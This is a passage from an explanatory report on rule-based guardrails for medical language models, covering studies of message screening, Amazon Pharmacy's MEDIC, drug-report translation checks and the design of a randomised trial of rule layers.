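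For the 20 intercepted outputs, the physician saw only the fixed message, which contains no clinical information. The physician rated none of the 20 as harmful but all of them as lacking critical information. These ratings cannot show whether the layer was right to withhold the model's answers. Rating the message as harmless may also be too generous, since a patient with stroke symptoms could lose time by receiving it instead of advice to call an ambulance.

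The layer allowed 98% of this model's outputs. If the 30 that the physician reviewed were typical, about 16% of all outputs were potentially harmful and reached the user, even though the reported violation rate was 0.0%. The sample is far too small for a precise estimate. The physician also did not review outputs from the model without the rule layer, so nobody can tell whether the layer reduced harm.

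Wu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and conclude that passing the rules is necessary for safety but does not guarantee correct advice. Calling it necessary seems too strong, because sound advice can break a rule about sources or format. On HealthBench Hard, no violations reached the user, but the Llama models scored only 0.02 to 0.07 out of 1 on the benchmark's scoring criteria, which are independent of the rules. The researchers attribute these low scores to the models' small size.

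### Screening messages from Medicaid patients

A larger study, *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tested guardrails on 2,000 text messages from patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio who were on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians reviewed each message to provide the reference answers, and identified 165 that described a hazard, such as an overdose or a worsening mental illness. The guardrails had to flag these messages when they arrived, rather than check a model's draft.

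| Tool | Hazards caught, of 165 | False alarms, of 1,835 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 10 (6.1%) | 32 (1.7%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3 (1.8%) | 10 (0.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 (29.7%) | 237 (12.9%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 (32.1%) | 252 (13.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with labelled examples | 36 (21.8%) | 151 (8.2%) |
| Word-based statistical classifier | 160 (97.0%) | 1,665 (90.7%) |

The language models were all prompted to put safety first and escalate when in doubt. Basu and colleagues required a tool to catch at least 80% of hazards and leave at least 80% of harmless messages unflagged before it could work without a physician. No tool or combination of tools met both requirements.

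One of the combinations was a guardrail with four parts, based on published frameworks for safe medical AI:

1. a safety prompt for Claude Opus 4.7
2. a content filter, which the researchers assumed would let every message in this test through
3. similar messages from earlier patients, with physicians' labels, which Claude received as examples
4. a separate classifier, for which they tried seven versions

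The guardrail flagged a message only if both Claude and a classifier flagged it, so it could not catch more than the 36 hazards that Claude caught with the labelled examples. With one classifier, it caught only 23.

If the software acts only when both of two checks flag a problem, the pair catches no more problems than the weaker check does alone. If it acts when either check flags one, the pair catches at least as many as the stronger check but raises more false alarms. A rule layer that withholds a draft whenever any rule fires works in the second way. Requiring a second model to confirm each block would reduce false blocks but let more harmful drafts through.

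The study also shows that physician-written test cases can overstate how well a system works. Claude with labelled examples caught every hazard in 41 such scenarios, but only about a fifth of the hazards in the real messages, which used simpler language and far more colloquialisms. The keyword rules did even worse. A hospital that writes rules about symptoms should test them on messages from its own patients.

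Basu and colleagues found two workable arrangements, both sending flagged messages to a clinician. One uses the word-based classifier with a less sensitive threshold than in the table. It catches 85.5% of hazards, the same share as in the invented example, but fewer than 10% of its alerts are correct, compared with 64% there. For every 1,000 messages, the clinician reads 729 and the system misses 12 hazards. The other arrangement misses only 5 hazards but requires the clinician to read 878 messages.

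All three language models now have successors, which may do better. The patients visited emergency departments about four times as often as adults on Medicaid generally, so the results may not apply to other groups. The researchers analysed old messages and did not measure whether any arrangement would have changed a patient's outcome.

### Amazon Pharmacy's MEDIC

Of these studies, the one from Amazon Pharmacy comes closest to a test in daily use. When a prescription arrives, a technician types the doctor's directions in standard wording and a pharmacist checks them. A mistake as small as typing "daily" instead of "weekly" for methotrexate could kill the patient.

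*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system that suggests the wording of medication directions to pharmacy technicians. Stanford's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* explains that standard language models at first made more errors than pharmacies' existing rules, so the team decided to combine the two.

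MEDIC works in three stages. Fixed rules expand the doctor's abbreviations and correct the spelling. A small language model then picks out the parts of the direction, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency. Finally, ordinary software assembles them into a sentence and fills in some missing parts from a drug catalogue. MEDIC makes no suggestion if any of these problems remains:

- A part conflicts with the catalogue, such as "apply" for a tablet.
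- The model has found two values for the same part.
- There is a dose but no verb, for a drug that needs both.
- The frequency is missing.
- The drug is a tablet or capsule and the dose is missing.

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with T5, a model they had trained on 1.5 million past directions, which always gave an answer. Human reviewers checked 1,200 prescriptions for near-misses, errors that a pharmacist would have to send back. The paper gives only ratios, for confidentiality. The table sets MEDIC's total to 1, and T5's figure for the withheld cases is the difference between its other two figures.

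| Prescriptions | Near-misses with MEDIC | Near-misses with T5 |
|---|---|---|
| MEDIC made a suggestion (about 80%) | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| MEDIC's rules withheld one (about 20%) | 0 | 0.93 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.51 |

Where both systems gave an answer, T5 made fewer errors. MEDIC did better overall only because its rules stopped it from answering in the cases where T5 made about 60% of its errors. This is good evidence that a few simple rules can identify the prescriptions a model is likely to get wrong. But the comparison treats every case MEDIC didn't answer as error-free, even though a technician still has to type those directions and may make a mistake.

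Pais and colleagues rounded the 20% to the nearest multiple of 20, so the true share could be from 10% to 30%. The 95% confidence interval for the overall ratio runs from 1.03 to 2.31, so Stanford overstates the result against T5 when it says that MEDIC beat the other systems "by a wide margin". Pais and colleagues also do not report a test of T5 with the same rules filtering its answers, which might have worked better than either system.

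The team then used MEDIC in the live pharmacy. Near-misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%) compared with the period before, and technicians accepted more suggestions and edited fewer of them. Other changes at the pharmacy between the two periods may have contributed. MEDIC also replaced an older system that already combined rules with machine learning, so the 33% reflects a change of the whole system, and how much of it came from the rules is unknown.

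Near-misses include only the errors that pharmacists noticed. If more polished wording made pharmacists check less carefully, near-misses would fall while more errors reached patients. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but the study did not measure patient harm.

MEDIC also compares what the technician types with the doctor's original directions and flags differences. It flagged 95.1% of 795 past near-misses. Pais and colleagues say that it performed differently in the live pharmacy, partly because of unpredictable human behaviour and poor data, but they give no figure for its live performance. The past cases included only errors that pharmacists had caught, which may be easier to detect than the ones they missed.

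During the live test, the software queued a prescription for review if a technician rejected or heavily edited a suggestion, or if an accepted suggestion led to a near-miss. Quality specialists reviewed the queue periodically, traced the cause of each problem and updated the drug catalogue or the model's training data. Correcting a catalogue entry changes what the first of the five checks blocks, so the specialists were in effect revising a rule while the system was in use. The paper does not measure the effect of these updates separately. Neither the paper nor Stanford reports how MEDIC performed after the test.

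### Guardrails for drug-safety reports

Drug companies receive reports of side effects from around the world, and an invented drug name in a translation could start a false safety alarm. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024), Hakim, Painter and colleagues built guardrails for a model that turns Japanese reports into English summaries. GSK paid for the study, which used the company's own reports.

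The hard rule compares the drug names in the original text and its translation, using a dictionary that links brand names to ingredients. If a name appears in only one text, the software sends the case for correction. In a random sample of 20 translations, the rule caught every drug name that reviewers had marked as invented. Even if all 20 translations had contained an invented name, catching every one would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 14%.

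The rule covers only a small part of what went wrong. Reviewers found errors in drug names in 59% of the 210 translations they examined, errors in side effects in 66% and errors in dates or times in 60%. The rule also missed some misspelled drug names, because when a translation contained both the correct name and a misspelled version, the software matched only the correct one. A similar check for side effects failed to match many terms even in human translations, so a hospital that enforced it strictly would probably block many translations wrongly.

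Hakim and colleagues also tried two statistical warnings. One is meant to detect documents that are not side-effect reports, and it ranked an unrelated document as more unusual than a real report about 80% of the time. The other measures the model's uncertainty about each word it wrote. Translations that reviewers considered clinically accurate tended to have higher uncertainty scores than inaccurate ones, so a company that sent only the most uncertain translations to a reviewer would tend to pick the better ones.

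### A trial of the rules themselves

None of the language model studies cited here tests in a trial how the rules alone affect patients, and none measures what happened after clinicians added a rule to a system already in use. Guardrails are also a small part of the wider research. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, places only six studies in a group that covers guardrails, documentation and similar support.

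Prospective studies have examined related questions. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites a crossover study by Ong and colleagues, in which a language model and a human reviewer together found more medication errors than either did alone. The model helped check prescriptions, and no rule layer constrained it. The Philadelphia and Dutch trials tested alerts in ordinary prescribing software.

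A trial of the rules needs two groups that use the same model version, instructions and software for extracting patient facts. In one group, the rule layer acts on its verdicts, while in the other it runs silently and only logs them. The hospital should randomise doctors instead of patients, because a doctor who has seen a rule fire for one patient may remember it when treating the next. If doctors share patients, the hospital should randomise whole clinics.

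The silent group raises the same ethical problem as silent running before release. The hospital could keep hard rules such as the metformin ban active in both groups and randomise only the soft rules. Instead, a pharmacist could act on the silent log. The trial would then compare the rules with a pharmacist's help, which for most hospitals is a more realistic alternative to the rules than no protection.

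The outcomes should not depend on the rule layer's own verdicts:

- Harm: events within 30 days, such as a serious bleed or an admission with lactic acidosis, judged by clinicians who do not know which group the patient was in.
- Delay: the time from the doctor's request until the patient receives suitable treatment, including any treatment that the rules wrongly held up.
- Workload: the minutes that reviewers and treating doctors spend on repairs, escalations and overrides.

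The team should also decide in advance how many serious delays would stop the trial, since delays ended the Philadelphia trial early.

The invented example gives an idea of the size required. Suppose one harmful recommendation in ten injures a patient, and delays caused by the rules injure three patients per 10,000 recommendations:

| Patients harmed per 10,000 recommendations | Without the rules | With the rules |
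|---|---|---|
| By a recommendation that broke a rule | 20 | 3 |
| By something no rule covers | 12 | 12 |
| By a delay that the rules caused | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 32 | 18 |

If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of cases with harm in the two groups, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 32 and 18 per 10,000, n is about 20,000 in each group, and reviewers would have to follow up all 40,000 cases.

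A more efficient comparison uses only the cases in which a rule fired. The silent log makes this possible. In the example, a rule fires on 269 of every 10,000 recommendations. About 17 of those patients come to harm without the rules and 3 with them, so p₁ is 6.3% and p₂ is 1.1%. The trial needs about 200 firings in each group. Doctors differ in how they respond, so cases from the same doctor are not fully independent. With ten firings per doctor and an agreement (ρ) of 0.05, the earlier correction raises the number to about 290 per group. Collecting that many firings for both groups takes about 22,000 drafts, or 55 days at 400 a day.

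One injury for every ten harmful recommendations is probably too pessimistic. Pais and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 1% of medication errors have adverse consequences. At that rate, the trial would need roughly ten times as many cases. It would take one hospital about a year and a half, and the vendor might have retired the model by then, so several hospitals would have to take part. They could also count dangerous prescriptions that the pharmacy dispensed, such as metformin for a patient with an eGFR below 30. These are more common than injuries, and hospitals can identify them from pharmacy and laboratory records without the rule layer's software.

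Comparing only the cases in which a rule fired would miss any change in how doctors handle the other cases. A doctor who trusts the rules may read the drafts they allow less carefully, and the 12 injuries that no rule covers could rise to 15. Reviewers should also read a random sample of allowed drafts from both groups and follow those patients for the same 30 days.

A hospital can test later rules with less effort by using the Dutch trial's stepped-wedge design to randomise the order in which its clinics receive each rule. The hospital would have released the rule in stages anyway, so the main extra work is measuring the same outcomes in every clinic from the start.
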